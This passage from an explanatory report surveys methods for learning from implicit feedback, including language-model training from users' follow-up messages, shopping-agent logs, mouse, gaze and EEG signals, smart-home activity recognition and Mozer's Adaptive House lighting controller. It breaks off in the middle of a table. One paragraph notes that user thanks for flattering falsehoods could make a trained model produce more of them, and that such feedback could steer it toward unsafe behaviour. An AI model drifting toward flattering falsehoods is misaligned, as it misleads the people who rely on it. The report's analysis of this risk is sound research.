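The feedback also needed heavy filtering. Training on unfiltered rewrites gained only 2.5 points, compared with about 23 with filtering. Part of the filter discards any rewrite that a reward model scores below the original. This removes harmful or confused feedback, but it also prevents users from teaching the system to give responses that the reward model scores lower.

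The training data also has a mismatch between the answers and the users' replies to them. Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama, to avoid training on ChatGPT's answers. A complaint that ChatGPT left out the statistics may therefore follow a Llama answer that includes them.

### A signal for every word

A complaint about an answer rarely applies to all of it. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to divide the feedback among individual words without a reward model or a rewritten answer.

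A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word (strictly, to each token, which may be only part of a word). The method takes the answer that the user has already seen and has the model calculate the probability of each of its words twice. The first calculation uses only the conversation up to that answer. The second also includes the user's next message, with an instruction to use it as guidance. The signal for each word is the logarithm of the ratio:

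signal = log [ P(word, given the conversation and the user's next message) / P(word, given the conversation) ]

Both probabilities also depend on the earlier words of the answer. The signal is positive if the word looks better in hindsight and negative if it looks worse.

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the assistant answers "Yes, definitely", and the user replies that one word would have been enough. With made-up probabilities, and ignoring the comma, the calculation looks like this:

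| Word | Without the reply | With the reply | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.60 | 0.90 | ln 1.5 = +0.41 |
| definitely | 0.30 | 0.03 | ln 0.1 = −2.30 |

Training then makes "Yes" a little more likely in that situation and "definitely" much less likely. A thumbs-down would have penalized both words. The update has the same form as COACH's in the previous section, except that it replaces the trainer's feedback f with the log-ratio, which has a separate value for each word.

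With this method, the model learns to answer as if it had already read the complaint. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions about users and models, the log-ratio for a whole answer equals the user's hidden reward for it minus a normalising term.

They trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations, which other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model compares answers with those of a reference model, Qwen3-8B's win rate rose from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent. Its score for following precise instructions rose from 83.9 to 85.0 per cent. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1 per cent, but its score on hard maths and coding questions fell from 9.0 to 7.8. Qwen3-8B gained less when trained on a random sample of conversations instead, and it got slightly worse at maths and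 coding.

These gains are modest, but they seem to come from the users' messages. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only to imitate the assistant's answers in the same conversations, its AlpacaEval win rate halved to 18.9 per cent. Many of those answers came from older, weaker models, and users had often complained about them.

The evidence for learning one person's tastes comes from simulated users. A language model played a user who liked short, casual, beginner-friendly summaries. The trained model beat its original version more than 85 per cent of the time after 50 exchanges, and more than 95 per cent after 200. When the simulated user's tastes reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. But the same language model played the user and judged the results, and real people don't comment so reliably on the style of every summary.

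The method handles one kind of irrelevant message well. In one example, a user asked for an email and then asked what 27 times 4 is. The signal was close to zero for every word because the sum had nothing to do with the email. Relevant but misguided messages are more of a problem. The signal depends on how the model interprets a reply, so a user who thanks it for a flattering falsehood may well make similar falsehoods more likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish harmless feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

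### Purchases and complaints together

An online shop can observe both what its customers say and what they buy. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a shopping assistant on both, using logs from Jingyan, an assistant that the Chinese retailer JD.com already runs. They call a purchase explicit feedback, but this report counts it as implicit because people buy things to have them rather than to give feedback.

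They trained the model on purchases first, using 6,303 sessions that ended in one. The model ranks the products that a search has returned, and its reward depends on where it places the one the customer bought:

reward = 1 / log₂(position + 1)

The reward is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.5 for third and 0.29 for tenth. Anything below tenth gets 0, and an answer in the wrong format gets −1. The model writes five answers to each request, and training reinforces those that score above the average of the five.

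The second stage uses the customers' next messages. A language model sorts them into five types and discards those in which the customer changes the subject or gives up. That left 8,249 messages:

- In 66 per cent, the customer added a requirement that the assistant could have worked out from the customer's profile, the conversation or common sense.
- In 24 per cent, the customer rejected the suggestions without giving any direction.
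- In 8 per cent, the customer pointed out that the assistant had ignored a stated requirement.
- In 2 per cent, the customer compared products and so revealed a finer preference.

The training then works much like Kleine Buening and colleagues' method. The model writes a new answer to the original request. A copy of the model also receives the customer's next message and an explanation of the complaint as input, and it supplies a signal for each word of the answer.

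| Training | Puts the purchased product first | Resolves the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 54.7% |
| Purchases only | 41.1% | 56.8% |
| Messages only | 27.8% | 60.1% |
| Purchases, then messages | 42.1% | 60.2% |

Learning from purchases mainly improved the model's choice of products, while learning from messages mainly improved its replies. This makes sense, since a purchase shows which product the user chose but not what was wrong with the conversation that led to it.

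All of this comes from old logs, and customers could only buy what the shop offered. The test rewards the model for predicting those purchases, not for helping the next customer find a better one. A purchase may not even reflect the buyer's own taste. In one of the paper's examples, a customer bought a box of preserved roses as a birthday present for a friend. An assistant that stored this as a personal preference would keep offering the customer flowers.

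The figures for resolved complaints also have a weakness, because the same language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, identified the complaints and judged whether the new answers resolved them. In another example, a customer who neither replied nor bought anything counts as having completely rejected the suggestions, though customers stay silent for many other reasons.

### Mouse and eyes

Chang and colleagues tested whether the way people read an answer shows whether they like it. Their data come from 59 online workers who chose topics they wanted to know more about and asked language models at least three questions about each. In 695 of the tasks, two models answered side by side and the worker said which answer was better. About ten times a second, a web page recorded the mouse position and estimated from the worker's webcam where they were looking.

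The argument for linking reading to liking is that people spend longer on an answer they like and tend to read it to the end. On average, workers were more likely to prefer an answer the further down they had read, although the effect levelled off at both extremes. Individual reading paths varied enormously, with a lot of jumping back and forth, and some people barely read the answers.

Chang and colleagues then trained programs to predict which answer each worker preferred. Guessing would be right about half the time. A program that used only the text was right 55 per cent of the time, and one that also used the mouse and gaze recordings was right 64 per cent of the time. Removing the gaze data lowered accuracy to 63 per cent, and removing the mouse data lowered it to 61 per cent, so the mouse data contributed more. Much of its contribution probably comes from scrolling. People have to move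 the mouse to a long answer to read it, so the mouse follows their eyes. With short answers, mouse and gaze were only weakly related, and the program relied more on gaze.

The 64 per cent accuracy is probably a little high, because Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful measurements by looking at all the data, including the preferences they later used for testing. Accuracy was 61 per cent with every measurement included.

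Side-by-side answers also make the task easier, because how a person reads one answer provides a baseline for the other, but most assistants show one answer at a time. When the program predicted a worker's score for a single answer, from 1 to 5, it explained only about 5 per cent of the variation. Workers rarely changed their score within a session, so there was little variation to explain, but a signal this weak is of little use to a system that needs a reward for each answer.

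The predictions were still useful for training. Chang and colleagues used them to train eight small language models with a form of DPO, and another model scored the results out of 10. The average score rose by 0.12 with predictions from text alone and by 0.35 with predictions that also used mouse data. Adding gaze to the mouse data had made the predictions more accurate, but it cut the gain to 0.19. Chang and colleagues suspect this was because the webcam data was noisy.

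The workers' own stated preferences improved the score by only 0.11, probably because the training method gave extra weight to confident predictions and the workers' statements came without any measure of confidence. Mouse movements are unlikely to reveal more about what people like than asking them does.

Users don't normally expect a website to interpret how they move the mouse. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their research might encourage companies to track mouse or eye movements without consent.

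### Faces and brains

Facial expressions can provide implicit feedback, but they are often less spontaneous than they seem. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* that some systems require people to consciously adjust their expressions or gestures. This makes the feedback explicit, as when a person frowns on purpose so that the robot will notice.

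Brain signals are harder to fake. When people notice a mistake, their brain briefly produces a characteristic electrical signal called an error-related potential, which electrodes in a cap can detect through electroencephalography (EEG). Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, used this signal as the only reward for a robot arm learning what a person's hand gestures meant.

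The person made one of three gestures, and the arm moved left, right or forward. If it moved the wrong way, the person noticed, and a program monitoring the EEG was supposed to detect the resulting error signal. The arm's reward was 0 if the program detected an error signal and 1 if it didn't. This made the task a contextual bandit, with the gesture as the state.

The program first had to learn what each person's error signal looked like. For the real arm, each person watched about 48 minutes of movements, one in nine of which was deliberately wrong. Seven people then controlled the arm for 60 movements each. Because mistakes were rare, Kim and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of mistakes the program detected and the share of correct movements it classified as correct. The mean was 90 per cent, with a range from 73 to 98. The arm moved the right way about 92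 per cent of the time.

Those numbers are impressive for a signal that nobody gives on purpose, but before each session Kim and colleagues trained the arm on another person's gestures with perfect simulated feedback, so that it wouldn't get everything wrong at first. For one participant, the program missed half of the arm's mistakes and the arm was still right 90 per cent of the time, which suggests that much of its accuracy came from this earlier training. Their simulated version of the task provides better evidence of learning, as seven people saw significantly fewer mistakes in the second half of the session than in the first. One person also tried the task without the earlier training, and learning was still stable.

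Later work has mostly revisited parts of the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025) replaced the yes-or-no reward with a graded one, 1 minus the estimated probability of an error signal. A simulated arm learned about as well with this reward as with a detailed hand-written one. But the EEG recordings came from 12 people in an earlier experiment, so they weren't reacting to this arm's actions.

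Santaniello and colleagues instead measured blood flow in the front of the brain with an infrared headband, which tolerates movement better than EEG. They recorded 25 people who watched or controlled a robot or a simple video game. Their programs distinguished good performance from poor with an average F1 score of 67 per cent, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Blood flow also lags behind events by five to seven seconds, and a robot may do several other things in that time.

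*Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, a short review from 2026, found 13 relevant studies, all done in laboratories.

Error signals may also miss some of the preferences a system needs to learn. They show that somebody noticed a mistake, such as an arm going left when the person had signalled right. A resident who would have liked the room a degree cooler may not produce an error signal.

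*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring liking. Ten people each looked at 130 computer-generated images and pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied with them. A program predicted their answers from the EEG just before the button press and was right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the program detects dissatisfaction, the system revises its instructions to the image generator and tries again, but it doesn't learn anything for the next image.

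Each person rated every image twice. Zhang and colleagues dropped the cases where the two ratings differed, because they expected indecision to produce no clear signal. A system in a home would have to deal with those cases too.

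## Recognising the activity that a preference depends on

A rating, a turned dial or a brain signal shows how the person reacted to the system's action at one moment. Whether the action was right often depends on what the person was doing, as with the resident who liked 22 degrees on the sofa but not on the exercise bike. *User in the Loop* gives the example of a room getting dark. Someone reading a book wants the light on and someone asleep doesn't, but the brightness sensor gives the same reading in both cases.

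The same request can also call for different actions. Brenon, Portet and Vacher (2018), in *ARCADES*, describe a resident who asks for light while washing up and wants the lamp above the sink. When the same person then sits down at the kitchen table and asks for light again, they want the lamp above the table.

Some systems work without recognising the user's activity. The Adaptive House, the subject of the next section, relied heavily on estimating which rooms were occupied. But occupancy can't distinguish someone reading from someone sleeping, because both are in the room and keeping still.

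### From sensor events to a label

Most home sensors produce events, each with a time, a sensor and a change of state, such as "21:40, bedroom motion, on". *DomusFM* (Fiori, Civitarese and colleagues, 2026) also turns continuous measurements into events, so that a sustained rise in bathroom humidity becomes "hot water running, on".

One event rarely identifies an activity. Motion in the hallway can indicate a different activity after motion in the bedroom than after the front door opens. Software therefore groups events into windows, which cover either a fixed time, such as one minute, or a fixed number of events. Fiori and colleagues use the latest 30 events, which might span a few minutes during cooking and several hours at night.

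Next, the system describes each window with numbers called features, such as how often each sensor fired, the average light level and the time of day. A classifier then compares the features with hand-labelled examples. It can output a single label or a probability for each activity, such as 0.7 for reading and 0.3 for sleeping. The activity becomes part of the state, so the preference model has one entry for "dark, reading, light on" and another for "dark, sleeping, light on".

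### Using what came before

An ordinary classifier labels each window separately. A sequence model also uses the preceding windows, which helps because people don't switch between reading and sleeping every minute.

The hidden Markov model was the standard sequence model for activity recognition for many years. It treats the activity as hidden and the sensor readings as visible. It uses the probability of moving from each activity to each other activity and the probability of each sensor reading during each activity.

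Suppose the system is certain that a resident is reading in bed, and the motion sensor then stays silent for ten minutes. In this invented example, a reader has a 10 per cent chance of falling asleep within ten minutes. The sensor stays silent for that long 25 per cent of the time when the resident is reading and 95 per cent of the time when the resident is asleep. The model multiplies the probabilities:

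- Reading: 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225
- Sleeping: 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095

Dividing each by their sum gives about 0.7 for reading and 0.3 for sleeping. If the sensor detects nothing for another ten minutes, and a sleeper has a 1 per cent chance of going back to reading, the probability of reading drops to about 0.31. A classifier that used only one window at a time would produce the same result for both periods.

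The hidden Markov model assumes that each reading depends only on the current activity. Simple versions also assume that, within an activity, the sensors fire independently of each other. Two motion sensors in the same bedroom usually fire together, so these versions count one movement as two pieces of evidence.

A conditional random field avoids this by not modelling how activities produce readings at all. It gives a score to each possible sequence of labels, by adding up weights for features such as "sleeping, and it is after eleven" or "reading, then sleeping". The probability of a sequence is then:

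P(labels, given the readings) = e^(score of those labels) / sum of e^(score) over all possible label sequences

Training adjusts the weights together, so the model can divide the weight between two sensors that always fire at once. The model can also use later readings to label an earlier moment. That is useful for compiling a diary of someone's day, but a light controller has to act before those readings exist.

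### How often the label is right

*User in the Loop*, by Karami and colleagues, reprints an earlier comparison of six methods for recognising activities on two sets of recordings, Sweet-Home and the French Health Smart Home. The figures are the percentage of labels that were correct. The "unknown" class covers moments when people were moving from one activity to another or doing two at once.

| Method | Sweet-Home, no unknown class | Sweet-Home, with unknown | Health Smart Home, no unknown class | Health Smart Home, with unknown |
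|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 75.00 | 71.90 | 74.86 | 64.90 |
| Random forest | 82.96 | 80.14 | 70.72 | 62.32 |
| Markov logic network, naive version | 79.20 | 76.73 | 75.45 | 66.81 |
| Hidden Markov model | 74.76 | 72.45 | 77.26 | 67.11 |
| Conditional random field | 85.43 | 83.57 | 75.85 | 69.29 |
| Markov logic network | 82.22 | 78.11 | 75.95 | 65.82 |

A support vector machine draws boundaries between activities in feature space, a random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, and a Markov logic network uses weighted logical rules.

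Without the unknown class, which includes transitions between activities, the hidden Markov model had the highest accuracy on the Health Smart Home recordings, at 77.26 per cent. With that class included, its accuracy fell to 67.11 per cent. All six methods lost between 6.5 and just over 10 percentage points. These losses were larger than most of the differences between methods, so the choice of method affected accuracy less than whether the test included the unknown class. A home controller has to handle transitions because people often want the lights changed as they move from one activity to the next.

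The conditional random field performed best on both datasets when the unknown class was included. Karami and colleagues still chose the support vector machine for their own system because it was much faster to train and their sensors resembled those of the Health Smart Home, where the methods had fairly close results.

### Language models and pre-trained models

*TRACE* (Shi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to try to supply the common sense that these methods lack. An ordinary recogniser first labels the activity in each minute. The language model receives these labels, a summary of where the person was and what they touched, a description of the home, and notes on when and where this person usually does things. It picks a label for each minute, then merges fragments and revises labels that don't fit the last half-hour or the person's routine.

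How much this helped depended on the home. In Aruba, a home in the public CASAS recordings, the system gave the correct label for 85.9 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 88.6 per cent of DeepCASAS, an older neural network. In another home, Milan, it scored 54.0 per cent, while three older recognisers each scored about 15 per cent. Shi and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty in Milan to long activities that trigger few sensors, especially sleep.

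Recognising activities in a new home is harder still. One of the older recognisers was right 84.6 per cent of the time in Aruba after training there, but only 30.4 per cent after training in Milan. The version with the language model fell from 85.9 to 55.8 per cent. Every buyer's home is new to the system on the first day, with no labelled recordings to train on.

Fiori and colleagues address the shortage of labels by training a model on unlabelled events from several homes, then adjusting it with a small amount of labelled data from the target home. They report weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for each activity and gives common activities more weight. On the Milan dataset, their model scored 0.72 with 5 per cent of the data labelled and 0.92 with 30 per cent, compared with 0.54 and 0.57 for DeepCASAS. On the hardest of the seven datasets, their model scored only 0.38 with 5 per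 cent labelled.

DeepCASAS therefore looks very poor in Milan in one paper and mediocre in the other. The two teams used different sets of activities and different measures, but much of the gap probably arises because Shi and colleagues counted time, while Fiori and colleagues counted windows of events. Suppose a resident cooks for an hour, which produces 180 windows, and sleeps for eight hours, which produces 20. A recogniser that gets all the cooking right and all the sleep wrong is correct for 90 per cent of the windows but 11 per cent of the time. Counting time is the better test for a heater that runs all night, but counting events may be better for a light that responds when somebody moves.

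Other researchers try to recognise activities without any labels from the new home, which they call zero-shot recognition. *Thou Shalt Not Prompt* (2025) attempts this by modelling sensor data and activities as language, without prompting a chatbot. However, *Foundation Models Defining A New Era In Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition*, a 2026 survey, describes models built specifically for sparse home events as still at an early stage.

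Shi and colleagues tell the language model to treat labels that don't fit a person's habits as doubtful unless the evidence is strong. This probably corrects many errors on ordinary nights, but if someone can't sleep and picks up a book at three in the morning, the system may well label them as asleep.

### Acting on an uncertain label

If the recogniser gives reading a probability of 0.7 and sleeping 0.3, the obvious policy is to take the likelier label and turn on the light. That ignores what happens if the label is wrong. Suppose the preference model has these values:

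| | If reading (0.7) | If sleeping (0.3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light on | +1 | −5 | −0.8 |
| Light off | −1 | 0 | −0.7 |

The average for each action weights its values by the probabilities:

average value of action a = sum over activities z of P(z) × Q(z,a)

The expected value of turning the light on is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−5) = −0.8. The expected value of leaving it off is 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 0 = −0.7. The system leaves the light off, although the resident is probably reading, because waking someone is so much worse than leaving a reader in the dark.

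With these values, the light should come on only when the probability of reading is above 5/7, or about 0.71, so the decision at 0.7 is very close. If the penalty for waking the resident were 4 instead of 5, turning the light on would average −0.5 and would clearly be the better choice.

The recogniser's probabilities therefore have to be calibrated, which means that when it gives reading a probability of 0.7, the person should be reading about 70 per cent of the time. Accuracy doesn't measure this, because a recogniser can pick the right label most of the time and still give it probabilities that are far too high. Shi and colleagues' system gives each minute a label, a runner-up and a short reason but no probability, so a controller would have to get one from somewhere else.

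The calculation also compares only "on" and "off". The system could instead wait ten minutes for more evidence, which in the earlier example would have made sleep the more likely activity. It could also ask the user, which a later section covers.

### Feedback filed under the wrong activity

A wrong label does harm a second time when the user reacts. At an earlier stage, before the system has learned how bad it is to wake someone, its estimate for "light on" is +1 during reading and only −1 during sleep. Weighted at 0.7 for reading and 0.3 for sleep, these average +0.4, so the system turns the light on. The resident, who was asleep, wakes up and switches it off, and the system converts this correction into a reward of −5.

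If the system applies the −5 to the more likely label, it lowers the estimate for reading. With a step size α of 0.5, that estimate falls from +1 to −2. The next evening the resident is reading, but the light stays off because the value of "off" is −1, which is higher than −2. The estimate for sleeping hasn't changed, so the system hasn't learned from its actual mistake.

The usual repair is to update every activity in proportion to its probability:

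Q(z,a) ← Q(z,a) + α × P(z) × [r − Q(z,a)]

| How the system files the −5 | Light on, reading | Light on, sleeping |
|---|---|---|
| Before the feedback | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| All under reading | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Spread 0.7 and 0.3 | −1.1 | −1.6 |
| Spread 0.07 and 0.93 | +0.8 | −2.9 |

Spreading the update helps because both estimates now move, but the estimate for reading still receives most of it. At −1.1, the light would still stay off for a reader, though only by a small margin. Over many evenings, each estimate also receives a share of the other activity's feedback, which makes the two estimates more alike.

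In the last row, the system uses the reaction as evidence about the activity. Suppose a reader would switch the light off 2 per cent of the time, and a sleeper would wake and do so 60 per cent of the time. After the correction, the probability of sleeping rises from 0.3 to about 0.93, so the system assigns most of the −5 to sleeping.

The 2 per cent depends on the assumption that readers like the light. If this resident prefers to read by a small clip-on lamp, the system will keep treating their corrections as signs of sleep and will take a long time to learn the real preference. Sensor readings after the correction are safer evidence. If the bedroom sensor records nothing for the next half-hour, the resident was probably asleep. Shi and colleagues' method revises old labels too late to help decide about the light, but a controller could hold the feedback until the label is settled.

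### Fewer entries to learn

Adding activities to the state makes the preference model much larger. In 2009, Khalili, Wu and Aghajan described a controller for lights and music whose state included the user's activity, location and the time of day. It divided the day into 288 five-minute slots, so ten activities and five locations would give 14,400 situations, too many for a user to give feedback on each one. The controller therefore shared feedback between neighbouring times, so that a reaction at 21:00 also counted at 21:05.

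A year later, Khalili, Wu and Aghajan (2010), in *Hierarchical Preference Learning for Light Control from User Feedback*, grouped the situations into a smaller number of routines. A camera network located the user and then recognised finer activities, such as reading, eating and cutting. When the user changed the light the system had offered, the system first learned a preference for the whole routine, then used further feedback to refine that preference for individual situations within the routine. It chose the brightness by balancing the user's satisfaction against the cost of energy.

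If reading at nine and reading at ten belong to one routine, a single correction applies to both. Learning is much faster according to the abstract, which gives no figure. Cameras distinguish reading from eating far better than a motion sensor could, but many people wouldn't accept the loss of privacy at home.

Karami and colleagues reduce the number of entries by finding out which facts matter for each action. Their system stores every reaction as a situation, an action and the feedback, and builds a reward model from these records. For turning on a light, for example, the room's brightness and the user's activity probably matter, while the user's gender probably doesn't. The learner replaces an irrelevant fact with a wildcard, so that one rule covers all its values. When new feedback contradicts a rule, the learner searches again for the facts that matter, and the system then works out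 a new policy from the revised rewards.

The experiments used only simulated users, whose preferences followed random rules that each depended on one to three facts. The learner found all the relevant facts and stopped making mistakes after 900 simulated reactions. A simpler program that memorised each reaction separately was still making mistakes after 10,000. The generalising learner is riskier early on, because a wrong wildcard applies one person's complaint to many situations where it isn't relevant.

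In a second run, Karami and colleagues reversed 3 per cent of the feedback at random. The learner still outperformed the simpler program, but it never fully recovered the users' rules. The situations in both runs were random combinations of facts that the learner received without error, so neither run used the activity recogniser. On the Health Smart Home recordings, the support vector machine got about 35 per cent of the labels wrong. A wrong label can contradict a correct rule, as reversed feedback does, and wrong labels would be far more common.

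### Leaving the activity out

Brenon and colleagues took the opposite approach and had a neural network learn its own description of the situation. Their system, ARCADES, carries out spoken commands in a flat with sensors in every room. It draws the state of the home as a floor plan with icons for lamps, doors, movement and the latest command. A network designed for images then estimates the value of each of 33 actions. The image stays the same size when somebody adds or removes a sensor, and residents can use it to check what the system has detected.

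Image networks need a lot of data, so Brenon and colleagues first trained theirs on up to 10 million interactions with artificial data, which took more than four days. They then used recordings of 15 people who had acted out daily life in the flat, training on 14 and testing on the one left out. These people never reacted to ARCADES. Instead, a program compared each of its choices with the correct action noted for the recording and gave +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, with a much larger penalty for doing nothing when the person had asked for something.

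ARCADES reached an F1 score of 67.5 per cent, compared with 46.0 per cent for a plain table of estimates. The table had the advantage that people had labelled the location and activity for it by hand, but it learned only from the recordings, without the millions of artificial examples that ARCADES learned from.

Brenon and colleagues found that the network had grouped the pictures by command and by location, but not by activity. Activity may still matter for preferences, because in this task the user had just said what they wanted, and the command and the room were usually enough to identify the device. When the experimenters removed the spoken commands, the score fell to about 20 per cent. A system that has to act without a command would need to extract more information from its sensors than this one did. The experimenters also tested the network on a person whose data it had not been trained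 on, which measures how well it works for people in general but not whether it could learn one resident's tastes.

### Whose preference is it?

In a shared home, the system needs to know who is doing an activity as well as what the activity is, since one person may like to read at 19 degrees and another at 22. Suman, Rivest and Etemad (2021), in *Towards Personalization of User Preferences in Partially Observable Smart Home Environments*, use such differences to work out who is at home, without cameras or fingerprints.

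Their system keeps a bell curve for each person's preferred temperature during each activity, and another for humidity. When the occupant stops adjusting the thermostat, the system compares the current setting with every curve. If the two readers' curves each have a standard deviation of one degree, and both people are equally likely to be at home, Bayes' theorem gives an 82 per cent chance that an occupant who settles on 20 degrees is the one who likes 19. After each session, the system creates a profile for a new person if no stored curve is close enough to the occupant's settings.

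The system keeps a separate table of action values for each known person. To choose an action, it averages the tables, weighting each by the probability that the person is present. This is the same calculation as for the reader and the sleeper, with people in place of activities.

Suman and colleagues also use these probabilities in the update, but they multiply the reward by the probability instead of scaling the step size, as the repair above does. Suppose the estimate for one person is 8, the reward is also 8, and the probability that this person is present is 0.1. Scaling the step size would leave the estimate at 8, since the prediction was right. Scaling the reward gives a target of 0.8, if we ignore later rewards, so a step size of 0.5 would cut the estimate to 4.4. Their step size of only 0.05 makes each error smaller, but the estimates for absent people still shrink.

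All the occupants were simulated. Each followed a standard formula for thermal comfort, and only one was at home at a time. The system identified the occupant correctly 98 per cent of the time with two possible occupants, 90 per cent with three, 76 per cent with four and 67 per cent with five. Random guessing among five would be right 20 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell because the curves overlapped more as the number of occupants grew.

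The gain in comfort was small. With two possible occupants, the average reward rose from 284 without the system to 291 with it. With five, it rose from 283 to 286, which is within the variation between runs. The simulated people could set the thermostat themselves and were already doing reasonably well without the system.

The system identified people faster with a separate curve for each person's activities than with a single curve per person, because two people who like the same temperature at rest may prefer different temperatures while exercising. But the experiment gave the system the correct activity every time. If a recogniser in a real home mistook exercise for rest, the system would compare the setting with the wrong curves and could attribute the feedback to the wrong person as well as the wrong activity.

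## A complete example: lighting control in the Adaptive House

Suman and colleagues tested their system on simulated people, but in the 1990s the computer scientist Michael Mozer installed a learning controller in a real house near Boulder, Colorado, and lived with it. The Adaptive House (or Neural Network House) learned how to set the lights from the way people used the switches, so nobody had to rate anything or enter a preference.

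The building was a three-room schoolhouse from 1905 (Mozer, *The Neural Network House*, 1998). Its renovation in 1992 included nearly five miles of wiring for more than 75 sensors. They reported each room's brightness, temperature, sound and movement, the settings of its lights, and whether its doors and windows were open. A program called ACHE ("adaptive control of home environments") set 22 banks of lights, each with 16 levels from 0 (off) to 15 (full).

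A lamp wired to a motion detector goes out when someone sits still with a book. ACHE avoided this by tracking which rooms were occupied. A room counted as occupied, even with no movement in it, until something moved in a neighbouring room that had been empty. Taken literally, that rule fails when two people are reading together and one goes to the kitchen, because the room they were in would then count as empty.

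### Putting a price on a switch press

ACHE minimised a cost in cents. Mozer, Dodier and colleagues, in *Lessons From An Adaptive House*, a set of lecture slides, give the two main prices, which combine like this:

cost = 7.2 × kilowatt-hours used + 1 × number of light banks the resident adjusted

A 60-watt bank at full brightness uses 0.06 kilowatt-hours in an hour, which costs 0.432 cents. One manual adjustment therefore costs as much as running the bank at full brightness for about two hours and 20 minutes.

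The cost needs both parts because a controller minimizing only complaints could leave every light on, while one minimizing only electricity use would leave them all off. Mozer also rejected training ACHE simply to copy the residents' settings, because that would ignore the electricity bill.

The designer chose the charge of 1 cent. A switch press doesn't show how annoyed the person was, and many people would pay more than a cent to avoid getting up from the sofa. Mozer explored two ways of pricing discomfort. One estimated the working time people lose when the house doesn't meet their preferences. The other adjusted the price over several months according to how much the residents were willing to pay for gas and electricity.

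### From 18,000 decisions to one

Lights have to respond quickly when someone walks in, so a controller that works in fixed time steps needs very short ones, about 200 milliseconds according to Mozer and colleagues. At that rate, it makes 18,000 decisions an hour for one room.

If the resident turns up a lamp one minute after sitting down, the controller has already decided 300 times to leave the lamp as it was, and any of those decisions could have been the mistake. Working out which earlier action a piece of feedback refers to is called the credit assignment problem. Discounting makes it harder, because with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the decision that mattered, made when the resident sat down, receives only about 5 per cent of the penalty.

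ACHE instead made a lighting decision only when something relevant happened, such as a person entering a room or the daylight changing. Mozer and colleagues compare this to the orienting response, the reflex that makes an animal turn towards a sudden noise. The time from one event to the next counted as a single step, even if it was an hour of quiet reading. ACHE chose a setting at the start of each step, added up the electricity used and any manual adjustments until the next event, and attributed the total to that choice.

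This works only if the cost between two events results from the choice made at the first. The controller also has to detect the events that matter. If someone finishes dinner and opens a newspaper at the same table, the sensors might not register a change, and a complaint about the dim light would then count against the setting chosen for dinner.

The biggest assumption is that lighting doesn't change what people do, so the resident would leave the room at the same time and go to the same place whatever ACHE did with the lamp. The next decision can then completely undo the last one, so the problem is a contextual bandit, like the night light in the first section.

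The assumption is nearly true for a short visit to the bathroom, but doubtful in other cases. For example, the brightness of a living room may affect whether somebody keeps reading past midnight or goes to bed. A controller that ignores such effects can't learn that dimming the lights at eleven helps someone get to sleep, or that it annoys a person who wanted to finish a chapter in the next room. Still, the assumption is probably worth making for lights because the gain in speed is so large.

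### The table and a misprint

ACHE stored its estimates of the expected cost of each setting in each state in look-up tables. Mozer and Debra Miller describe the state in a chapter called *Parsing the Stream of Time*. The state depended mainly on how much natural light the room had and on a rough guess at the residents' activity, based on their recent movements between rooms.

The general update rule for such a table, in the notation used earlier but with a cost c in place of the reward, is:

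Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [c + γ × min Q(s′,a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and the minimum is over all the actions a′ available there. The chapter and the slides both print "max" instead of "min", which must be a mistake. Since Q is now a cost, "max" would evaluate each decision as if the controller would make the worst possible choice next. "Min" also fits the slides' definition of Q as the minimum expected cost and their rule that the controller picks the action with the lowest Q.

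The misprint makes no difference for the lights. If today's setting has no effect on later costs, the discount factor γ can be 0, and the whole term disappears. That leaves the first section's update rule, with a cost in place of the reward.

### Learning in fractions of a cent

ACHE was initially set up as if residents didn't care about the light level, so the only cost it predicted was electricity. Leaving the lights off was therefore cheapest, and the first person to enter a room stayed in the dark.

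Take a 60-watt bank, a learning rate α of 0.3 and a visit of 15 minutes, and assume that power is proportional to the setting. The lowest level above "off" that the controller uses is 6 out of 15. For this example, let the others be 9, 12 and 15. Full light for 15 minutes costs 0.06 × 0.25 × 7.2 = 0.108 cents. "Off" costs nothing until the resident switches the light on, which adds a charge of 1 cent:

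new estimate for "off" = 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 cents

That is nearly three times the cost of full light, so on the next visit the controller turns the light on at level 6, the cheapest setting nobody has complained about. If the resident turns it up, the controller adds 0.3 cents to the cost of level 6 too and tries level 9 on the following visit. A resident who wants level 12 gets it on the fourth visit, after three corrections. Mozer likewise reports that training took only three or four trials.

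Longer stays need more corrections because the electricity costs more relative to a complaint. Running the light at level 6 for two hours costs 0.06 × 2 × 7.2 × 6/15 = 0.346 cents. After one override, the estimate for "off" is 0.3, still below the electricity cost, so the resident finds the room dark a second time. The second override raises the estimate to 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.51, so the light comes on at the third stay.

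ACHE also learned faster by using the fact that if one light level is too dim, every lower level is too dim as well. One complaint about level 9 can therefore raise the cost estimates for 6 and "off", even though the controller tried neither that evening. The table below shows this for a resident who wants level 12 during two-hour stays. After each complaint, ACHE charges the rejected level and all lower ones 1 cent plus the cost of the electricity each would use.

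| Stay | Level tried | Off | Level 6 | Level 9 | Level 12 |
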